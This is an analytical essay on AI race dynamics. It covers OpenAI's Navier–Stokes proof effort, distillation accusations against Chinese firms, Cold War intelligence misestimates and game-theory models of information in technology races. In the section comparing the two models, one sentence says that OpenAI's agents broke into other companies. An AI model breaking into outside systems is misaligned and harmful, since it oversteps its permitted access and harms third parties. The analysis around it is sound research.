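OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company came to work on the problem, which asks whether the speed of an initially smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can grow without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and the model was doing far better than its predecessors on benchmarks, including in mathematics. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It then set the new model to work on all the open ones, along with a few other important problems and some easier ones.

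One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed the most useful ideas between groups. It also switched them to a newer version of the model while they worked. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 proved that the flow can break down. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a version for the proof checker Lean.

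OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the chunks of text a model writes) across all the problems. Willison calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that this would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

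The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI contacted them only after it had checked its own proof, and it still believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. They had actually solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The mix-up is understandable because researchers often work on the two sets of equations in parallel, according to Quanta Magazine. But OpenAI had heard that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and the pair's result solved neither.

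It was also unclear whose achievement it was. Altman said the rumours had credited Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said Alpöge's own posts had led the company to think the project was at least partly Anthropic's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He also said the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models. They had also used OpenAI's tools, and Buckmaster asked whether their drafts in its coding tool, Codex, had helped OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it had not looked at any specific user's data and had not seen the work before the pair published it, but that it couldn't rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. If a developer's staff use a rival's product, the rival could learn from their prompts what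 they are working on, although nobody has shown that this happened here.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) treats the episode as documented evidence that developers respond to signs of a competitor's progress. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI was watching for such signs and would act on unconfirmed news, but weak evidence that a rumour can speed up AI development as a whole. OpenAI also cited its new model's sudden improvement as a reason for the effort, so it might have tried these problems soon anyway. Spending a few million dollars on mathematics is also a much smaller decision than bringing forward a training run.

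By publishing on 8 September, OpenAI also told its rivals that it had an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". It had started training the model 11 days earlier. Anthropic's rivals had waited at least six weeks to hear about Mythos Preview. In principle, a developer could start a false rumour with almost no effort to provoke a rival into this kind of disclosure, but the rival might instead work faster and publish nothing.

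### The distillation dispute

Anyone who can query a released model can find out what it does well, and with enough answers can distil it. On 8 September, the day OpenAI announced its proof, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. In an advisory described in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies allege millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024, with DeepSeek drawing on 12 models and Moonshot on 18. According to the agencies, distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, and Beijing tacitly encourages it but doesn't direct it. They accept that distillation also has legitimate uses.

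China's commerce ministry answered the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It accused Washington of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but said it was willing to discuss AI with Washington on equal terms.

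The ministry's defence of the practice suggests that the two governments disagree more about how much Chinese companies distil American models, and whether it is wrong, than about whether they do it. In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. It drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents.

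It remains unclear how much of China's progress depends on distillation. The American agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, while Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress in a quote published by Just Security. The answer matters to an American leader considering a slowdown because it affects how much the slowdown would also hold back Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that better ways of detecting distillation could leave companies that rely on it with fragile models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

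A company that distills a rival's model learns nothing about models the rival hasn't released. The rival may learn more from the queries it receives. According to the advisory, Moonshot's queries were aimed at skills such as coding, data analysis and computer vision, which suggests where Moonshot wanted to improve. But the American companies first have to work out who is sending the queries, and queries about coding don't show how well Moonshot's best internal model can code.

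### Theft and state intelligence

A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers set in training) gets the model itself and learns what it can do. Stolen plans or research notes can show what a rival will try next. Axios notes that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Known cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens, because a successful thief may never be caught.

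Strategy games give some idea of how people behave when they can steal rivals' work. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players play governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on three lead facilitators' experience of 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across the games. Teams also often reached transformative AI at the same time. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety.

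These games can't show how likely theft is in the real world. Players don't risk prison or retaliation, and they know the game will end in a few hours. The facilitators' impressions also come from a game designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. At most, the games suggest players in a race like this often think stealing is worthwhile.

Governments can combine stolen material with informants, intercepted messages and reports from their own companies, so they may know more about a foreign rival than any single company does. But they may not share what they know with the companies, and Cold War agencies sometimes badly misjudged their rivals' arsenals. The September advisory described in unusual detail which American models each Chinese company had used. That detail covered only what the Chinese companies had taken from the United States, and a leader would still need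 to know what they had built with it.

### Security and knowing who is ahead

Tight security protects a lead but can leave each side less sure how long the lead is. Suppose both sides have tight security and the leader estimates that it is six months ahead, with a standard deviation of three months. If people and ideas moved more freely, the rival would copy more and the lead would fall to four months, but the leader's estimate would be more precise, with a standard deviation of one month.

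The chance that the rival passes the leader during a two-month halt is then about 9% with tight security and 2.3% with looser security. The worked example from the case for racing assigned a loss of 50 to losing the lead and a gain of 2 to the halt. The expected loss from being passed is therefore 4.6 with tight security and 1.1 with looser security, so the leader should race with tight security but halt with looser security, even though its lead is then shorter. If leaks cut the lead to three months, however, the chance of being passed rises to 16% and the leader should race.

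The example assumes that information flows both ways. If only one developer loosens its security, it shortens its lead and learns nothing about its rival. Each developer would prefer to keep its own secrets and discover the other's, but if both keep their secrets, neither can tell who is ahead.

Undetected theft is worse for the leader because it shortens the lead without changing the leader's estimate of it. If the leader is six months ahead and a rival secretly copies three months' worth of work, the leader may think it can safely halt for four months, but that would leave it a month behind. The rival knows roughly how far along both of them are.

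Loosening security just to help rivals judge each other's progress would not be sensible. If a dangerous model's weights are stolen, someone else can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back.

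## Whether leaders overestimate their rivals

Even a well-informed leader can only estimate its rival's progress within a wide range. If leaders usually think their rivals are closer than they are, many who race as a precaution have more time than they believe. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argued from American history that this mistake is easy to make. Scientists pushed for crash programmes to build the atomic bomb in the 1940s and long-range missiles in the 1950s, and both times the feared opponent had decided against a crash programme of its own.

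### The German atomic bomb

American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the wartime nuclear laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Compton had seen no intelligence on the German project. He assumed that German scientists were as clever as his own and had reached the same conclusions. They had seen the same possibilities, but that summer Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort and did not make it a priority.

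By the end of 1943 the British thought Germany was making no real progress toward an atomic bomb. They had a spy in Germany, could easily follow the movements of its leading nuclear physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while definite possibilities remained. The British failure to find a bomb project was evidence that none existed, but it didn't rule one out.

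The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe, settled whether Germany had a bomb. They read captured documents, inspected laboratories, interviewed scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In late November 1944 their scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves doesn't seem to have been fully convinced until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the German material and the people who worked on it.

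The American bomb project did not slow down. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen that the country was probably in a race, and by June he spoke of the race in the past tense. At the end of the year the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because there was no longer a German bomb to deter, the only scientist to leave for that reason. The others finished the bombs that the United States dropped on Japan, which had no atomic weapons.

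The Germans, by contrast, underestimated their rival. TIME reported that Goudsmit told a Senate hearing that top German physicists had thought atomic weapons were a century away and that the Allies were even further from success than Germany was.

### The bomber gap

At an air show in July 1955, the Soviet Union seems to have flown the same ten Bison heavy bombers, probably all it had, past the reviewing stand in different formations. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, Western observers thought they had seen at least 20 and estimated from normal readiness rates that there could be 40 in total. They also assumed that Soviet factories were now producing bombers at full speed, so their forecasts rose quickly.

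Between 1955 and 1957, American agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 700–800 heavy bombers. It never had more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. In 1954 the agencies had also expected it to have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, but it acquired about 70.

U-2 spy plane photographs began to correct the error in July 1956, when they showed no Bisons at any of nine Soviet bomber bases. The White House relied on these pictures to turn down Air Force requests for extra B-52 bombers, but it couldn't tell Congress why without revealing the flights, so the public alarm continued. Official forecasts took longer to come down. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son and aide, shows that the forecast of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1960 fell from 400–600 in one annual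 estimate to 100–200 in the next. By then the United States had greatly expanded its own bomber fleet, which Belfield puts at more than 2,500 aircraft.

### The missile gap

American analysts had expected the Soviet Union to have working intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. After what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction" to these events, the analysts moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 and thought the Soviets could have 500 missiles by mid-1961.

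The agencies had calmed down somewhat by the time of their next major forecast, which they approved in February 1960. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint it alongside the number of launchers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
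| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Soviet Union had decided to deploy only a handful of its bulky first missile and wait for a better one. American analysts saw that tests of the first missile were continuing and assumed the Soviets would deploy many. They had evidence against this. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated that a force of 500 would need up to half a million construction workers, and nobody could find signs of a workforce near that size. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites without identifying an operational missile outside the test range. The Air Force replied that the United States must be looking in the wrong places.

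Satellite photographs resolved most of the dispute in the summer of 1961. In September the agencies cut their estimate of current strength to 10–25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). This was still too high, but their new forecast of 75–125 launchers by mid-1963 was correct. The Air Force dissented and forecast about 250.

That October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, let Moscow know in a speech that the Americans had seen through its claims. The United States then had about 40 ICBMs, ten times as many as the Soviet Union, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by the late 1960s. Of the corrections in these three episodes, only the U-2 photographs clearly led an American leader to refuse weapons he might otherwise have bought.

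### Rivals who arrived early

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb, expecting it years too late. In July 1948 CIA analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) notes that the analysts had repeated the 1953 date five days before the test. They repeated it again in September, three days before President Truman announced the test, according to the National Security Archive. Groves had predicted 20 years, and Truman thought the Soviets would never build a bomb, as War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts.

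The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys and believed that a shortage of rich uranium ore would hold the Soviet Union back, even though they had good reason to doubt it. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of distilled calcium a month for the Soviet Union, when the whole United States made 3–5 tons of calcium a year. The plant's monthly output was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal, and nobody needed that much calcium of such purity for anything else.

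They also based their timetable on the American project, although Soviet scientists had the help of spies and already knew that a bomb would work. In June 1947 they calculated a worst case by assuming that the Soviet Union would from then on progress as fast as the Americans had. Even this gave a date of January 1950, four months after the first Soviet test took place.

The historian Vince Houghton blames the intelligence failure over the Soviet Union on the way the United States organised its nuclear intelligence. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that the effort against Germany succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, and that nobody had the same control over the Soviet effort. Underestimating a rival could also speed up a race. The shock of the Soviet test helped prompt NSC 68, the 1950 report that called for massive American military spending.

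DeepSeek's R1 produced a similar shock in AI when the company released it in January 2025, with open weights and scores close to those of OpenAI's o1 on many math and coding tests. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day as investors wondered whether AI developers needed so many chips. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said in May 2024 that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China. The gap between the two countries' public models was then 14 months on Epoch AI's index, but R1 came out only four months after o1.

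R1 is weaker evidence about leaders than the Soviet test because those visibly surprised were mostly investors and politicians. Amodei wrote that month that DeepSeek's previous model, V3, was close to American models seven to ten months older. He thought its low cost roughly followed an existing trend.

### What pushes estimates up

Garthoff, who worked on these estimates at the CIA, thinks analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case because they believed an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to unnecessary precautions. Precautionary racers reason the same way. A leader can sensibly prepare for the worst, but if analysts have already built that caution into their estimate, the leader may count it twice. Suppose analysts think the rival is six months behind but report four to be safe. If the leader then subtracts its own two-month margin, it will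 act as if the rival were only two months behind.

Some agencies also gain when a threat looks large. In 1960 the Air Force, which had the most to gain from fear of Soviet missiles, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA was in between. Bird and Bird say that the services knew these figures would affect their shares of the defence budget. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the Army and Navy had no wish to help the Air Force get more money, and their estimate was still more than ten times too high.

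AI companies can benefit from either high or low estimates of their rivals' progress. A company that wants lighter regulation benefits if politicians think China is close behind, while a company selling shares benefits if investors think it is far ahead of its rivals.

Secrecy lets people fill gaps in the evidence with what they already believe. When the Soviet Union paused ICBM tests for a long period in 1958–59, the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and was already going into service. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly suspected technical problems. Analysts knew just as little about the Soviet atomic bomb, but they took the lack of evidence for a lack of progress. Secrecy therefore makes estimates less accurate, but not always too high.

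Rivals can also mislead a leader deliberately. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in June. Two years later Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. But the Soviet Union had earlier kept its atomic bomb project secret to avoid provoking an American build-up. A rival has reason to exaggerate its progress if it hopes to deter the leader, but to hide it if it needs time to catch up.

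### What pushes them down

People often consider their own abilities but forget their competitors'. In an experiment by the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, players decided whether to enter a market that only a few could enter profitably. More entered when profits depended on skill than when profits depended on luck, and the entrants as a group often lost money. Each entrant had apparently overlooked that the others also thought themselves skilful. The German physicists and Truman seem to have made a similar mistake.

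The psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy found in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008) that whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves depends on how hard the task is. On hard quizzes, people tended to overestimate their own scores but also to think they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they tended to underestimate their own scores but think they had done better than others.

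Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's. Suppose somebody expects to get five out of ten quiz questions right, finds the quiz very hard and scores two. They may guess that they got three. They know less about how the other players did, so they stay closer to their original expectation and guess that the others got four. They now believe they are below average, even if everyone scored two. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores eight, by the same reasoning they would guess seven for themselves and six for the others.

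This could explain why Americans feared Germany in 1942, when their own bomb project was difficult and unfinished, and dismissed the Soviet Union after they had built a bomb themselves. It doesn't fit the German physicists, who thought a bomb was extremely difficult to build and still believed they were ahead.

If the finding carries over to AI, a developer will tend to think rivals are doing better when it is struggling with its next model, and that they are behind when its new model has exceeded its expectations, even though they may have just had the same breakthrough. The second situation may have been more common by 2026, since people inside Anthropic and OpenAI described recent advances as shocking. But companies know more about each other than quiz players do, and they employ people to correct their first impressions.

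### What AI developers have got wrong

There is little direct evidence from AI. OpenAI overestimated a competitor when it believed that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved Navier–Stokes, but that error concerned one mathematical result and lasted only a few days.

xAI probably underestimated OpenAI's next ChatGPT update in its lawsuit, if the complaint reflected what its researchers believed. Schmidt underestimated a rival too, but he no longer ran an AI developer at the time.

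A proper test of whether leaders overestimate their rivals would compare a developer's dated internal forecasts of its rivals with what those rivals actually had at the time. No frontier developer has published such a record. Comparing released models isn't a substitute, because it doesn't show what developers believed about each other's unreleased models.

### Bias or wide error

Belfield chose his two main cases because they fit his warning. When readers objected that he had given little weight to cases such as the Soviet atomic bomb, he agreed that he hadn't shown whether overestimating rivals was more common than underestimating them, and said he had meant to offer a cautionary tale. Another reader thought the atomic scientists had made the right decision given what they knew. Belfield largely accepted this but found it striking that the build-ups continued after the overestimates were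 discovered.

Even if leaders had no bias, a collection of needless races would contain mostly leaders that overestimated their rivals. Suppose three leaders each have a rival six months behind, and they estimate the gap at two, six and ten months, which is right on average. If a leader sprints only when it thinks its rival is less than four months behind, only the first will sprint. A historian who looks only at sprints will therefore find only a leader that overestimated its rival. Looking only at leaders caught by surprise will turn up underestimates instead.

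Broader records don't show consistent overestimation. Garthoff lists other American errors about Soviet forces in the 1950s, split fairly evenly between overestimates and underestimates. Analysts overestimated the growth of the submarine fleet, for instance, and expected aircraft carriers that didn't appear. They underestimated military spending, and they underestimated the number of medium bombers while greatly overestimating the number of heavy ones.

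Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared how American, British and German intelligence agencies tracked other countries' nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He judged that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time. Among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates. Bollfrass thinks intelligence agencies have a worse reputation than their record warrants because inquiries and journalists concentrate on big, unrepresentative failures. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American estimates of nuclear programmes, describes a more uneven record, with errors in both directions.

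Most of the countries Bollfrass studied were far behind the United States, so his ratio may not apply to a close and frightening rival. The three famous overestimates were all of such rivals, which is some evidence that fear raises estimates. But the Soviet Union was already a feared rival in 1949, and the United States badly underestimated it. The history supports the narrower claim that estimates are likely to be too high when analysts have little evidence, plan for the worst and work for an agency that wants to build more, especially just after a rival has surprised them.

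A leader can't apply a standard correction for this. In the earlier example of a two-month halt, a leader whose best guess is a four-month lead, with a standard deviation of three months, should race. It would have to raise that guess to about seven months before the halt became worthwhile. The historical record doesn't justify adding three months as a rule, and in 1948 a similar correction would have made the American error worse.

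## Whether knowing the rival's position makes a race safer

A leader that can't use a rule to correct its estimate of a rival's progress could try to find out where the rival stands. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends devoting significant intelligence resources to assessing Chinese progress, because a project that wrongly believes it is in a close race may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely. The earlier example of a two-month halt also supports this, since a leader with a comfortable lead could risk stopping once it was sure of that lead.

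But in that example the rival carried on as before. If the rival also learns how close the race is, both sides may change how much risk they take, possibly taking more. Two game-theory papers reach different conclusions about whether a race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities.

### When the slightest lead wins

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Four quantities describe the race:

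- **Capability** (c) is how fast a team could work if it took no precautions. The model picks it at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- **Safety** (s) runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1. It is also the probability that the team avoids a disaster if it wins.
- **Score** is c − s. The highest score wins, so every bit of safety costs the same amount of speed.
- **Enmity** (e) is how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

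A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, which hits everyone. Each team chooses its safety level once. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, n teams choose as follows:

- **No information:** nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and every team chooses µ/(en).
- **Private information:** each team knows only its own capability and chooses c/(en − e + 1).
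- **Public information:** everyone knows every capability, and the winner chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the next team.

If a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

The Δ/e rule holds because the leader is as safe as it can be without giving the second team a reason to overtake. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 25%. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just below 5%, and winning would then be worth about 0.05 to it. Losing is worth the same, because the leader's win has a 25% chance of being safe and a rival's safe win is worth 0.2 to the second team. If the leader were any safer, the second team would overtake. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can choose 75%, and with a lead of 0.8 or more it can be completely safe.

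Averaged over all the capabilities two teams might have, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | No information | Private | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

A race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because no team can tell that it is weak and needs to gamble. Real developers know at least something about their own models, so the comparison between private and public information is more relevant to them.

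With private information, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With public information, the winner takes big risks whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are strong. As µ grows, it becomes much less likely that every team is weak, but only somewhat less likely that the best two are close. Raising µ from 4 to 8 at an enmity of 1 cuts the risk from 8% to 2% with private information, but only from 23% to 12% with public information.

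Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, which is true information that can do harm when it spreads. They write in their summary that danger rises as teams learn more about each other, but the third row of the table shows exceptions in their model. Public information is safer than private when enmity is low and cutting corners can make up for most differences in capability. At an enmity of 0.5, public information becomes more dangerous than private only once µ exceeds about 1.7.

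Public information is more dangerous when there are more competitors. With µ at 8 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12% to 27% if information is public. If it is private, the risk falls slightly, from 2.1% to 1.6%, because the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the stronger of two.

### When luck also matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model but give the side with the lower score some chance of winning. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. A state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. If d is 0.2, the leading state wins 60% of the time when m is 2, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

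Decisiveness rises as researchers move from searching among many possible approaches to improving a technology they already understand. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race had become more decisive and safety received less weight as a result.

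Public information has two opposing effects in their model. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners. Solving their equations for a decisiveness of 6 and an enmity of 0.9 shows how much the gap matters when both states know it:

| Lead in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
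| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 50% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 29% | 72% | 46% |
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 85% | 10% |

The laggard stays reckless even when it is far behind, but it seldom wins. Its low chance of winning does not always make a large gap safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, if the two sides are bitter enough rivals, a capable laggard may deploy a dangerous technology before it catches up. In that case, the shared risk can fall if the laggard catches up.

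Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, averaged over all possible capability gaps with µ at 1.44 and enmity (e) at 0.9, public information is safer than private when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. This is because rivals who know they are close respond strongly to decisiveness. Two equally capable states each choose a safety level of 2/(me), which is 11% when m is 20, 37% when it is 6 and 74% when it is 3. With private information, states respond more gradually, because a weak state never learns that it has little chance and so keeps taking risks.

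The threshold of 6 is specific to this example and would change with µ and enmity. Public information also adds only a limited amount of risk in this example. If the higher score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% at these values, whether information is private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information. A preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), also claimed that having no information is always at least as safe as having public information. The published paper says only that it is safer than public information for much of the range of values.

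### Where the models part

The disagreement comes mainly from how much a tiny lead improves a team's chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two equal teams that know they are equal abandon safety completely, because cutting safety slightly more than the other team would turn a tie into a certain win. In the later model, luck also affects who wins, so a small cut improves a team's chance only slightly and both teams keep some precautions. The earlier model is the later one with decisiveness set to infinity.

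The papers also differ on whose system can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's, while Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser's system adds to the danger. The second assumption fits AI better, since OpenAI's agents broke into other companies without OpenAI having won. Under it, each side benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer. With no information and an enmity of 0.9, safety falls by up to 45% if both systems contribute equally to the danger. But the race becomes more dangerous in all three information conditions, so this difference doesn't explain why the papers disagree about information.

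Emery-Xu and colleagues consider only two states, so their more favourable result for public information may not carry over to five or six companies.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Developers mostly improve the same kind of model with more computing power and better training, which suggests that a small advantage should count for a lot. But the companies often overtake each other, so a small lead doesn't settle who will be ahead later. Developers' beliefs also matter, because they choose their precautions according to how decisive they think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid, certain progress could make a race more dangerous than it needs to be. Their example was the excitement about language models, which has turned out to be better founded than they expected.

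### Finding out without telling the rival

In both papers, either each side learns the other's capability or neither does. But a leader with a good spy, or a confidential report from an inspector, could know its rival's position while the rival didn't know the leader's.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas can be extended to this case. Take two teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 and an enmity of 1, and assume that a team that doesn't know the other's capability behaves as it would with private information.

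| Who knows the other's capability | Winner | Winner's safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Stronger team | 60% |
| Only the stronger team | Stronger team | 70% |
| Only the weaker team | Weaker team | 40% |
| Both | Stronger team | 20% |

If neither team knows the other's position, the stronger one chooses 60% safety because its rival might be better than it really is. If the stronger team secretly learns its rival's position, it can raise its safety to just under 70% and still win. If only the weaker team learns its rival's position, it can overtake by cutting its safety from 50% to just under 40%. When both know, safety collapses because the stronger team has a lead of only 0.2 to protect and its rival can see exactly how much to cut.

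So a leader usually has good reason to find out how close its rival is, but should be more careful about revealing its own position. In this extended model, moving from private to public information makes the winner safer only if the weaker team has less than half the stronger team's capability, or less than two-thirds at an enmity of 0.5. Disclosure between the leading American companies could well reveal a close race. The gap between the United States and China is probably larger, so disclosure there is more likely to make the race safer, though nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into the models' units of capability.

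Sharing the gains can make disclosure safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by companies to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. This lowers the effective enmity because losing matters less. For example, suppose companies with an enmity of 0.8 pledge half of such profits, and would mind the money going to those causes half as much as a rival winning it. The effective enmity falls to 0.5, and a winner with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 40% instead of 25%. The paper finds that companies are often more willing to join once everyone's capabilities are public, and that those that pledged earlier rarely want to withdraw after learning their rivals' capabilities.

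### Evidence from real and laboratory races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War races. The United States built missiles in a hurry because it thought it was behind, and they argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this. Their explanation fits the years before 1961. But the model also predicts that a clear leader will relax, and the United States continued its build-up after its leaders learned that they were far ahead.

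Sputnik is a better example of close rivals speeding up. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme until the Soviet success in October 1957. The United States then hurried, failed with a launch in December and put its first satellite into orbit in January. South Africa is a less convincing example of secrecy preventing a close race. It hid its nuclear weapons programme and avoided a race, but it built only six bombs and was never close to either superpower.

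A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that leaders relax. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 300 people race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe and advance one step, or choose Unsafe, advance one and a half steps and receive a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

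Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. Being ahead had no such effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. They also never hid the players' positions, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have made the race safer. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, unlike an AI disaster that harms everyone.

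### What the models leave out

In both models, each side makes a single choice and can't respond to what the other does. A developer that sees its rival slow down can't slow down too, and neither developer can agree to stop if the other does. The models therefore leave out one of the main benefits that supporters of disclosure expect. In models where rivals watch each other over time, such as those of Fudenberg and Koh, information can help them sustain restraint.

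The model also fixes capability before the race begins, so information changes how cautious a developer is but can't help it catch up. In reality, such information can help, as OpenAI's rivals showed after the release of o1. A developer can also choose when to disclose its progress. If it does so only when it has a comfortable lead, rivals may take its silence as a sign that the race is close.

Both models also assume that public information is true. Khrushchev's public boasts about Soviet missiles were false, and they encouraged the American build-up he had hoped to deter.

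## How long progress can stay hidden before restraint breaks down

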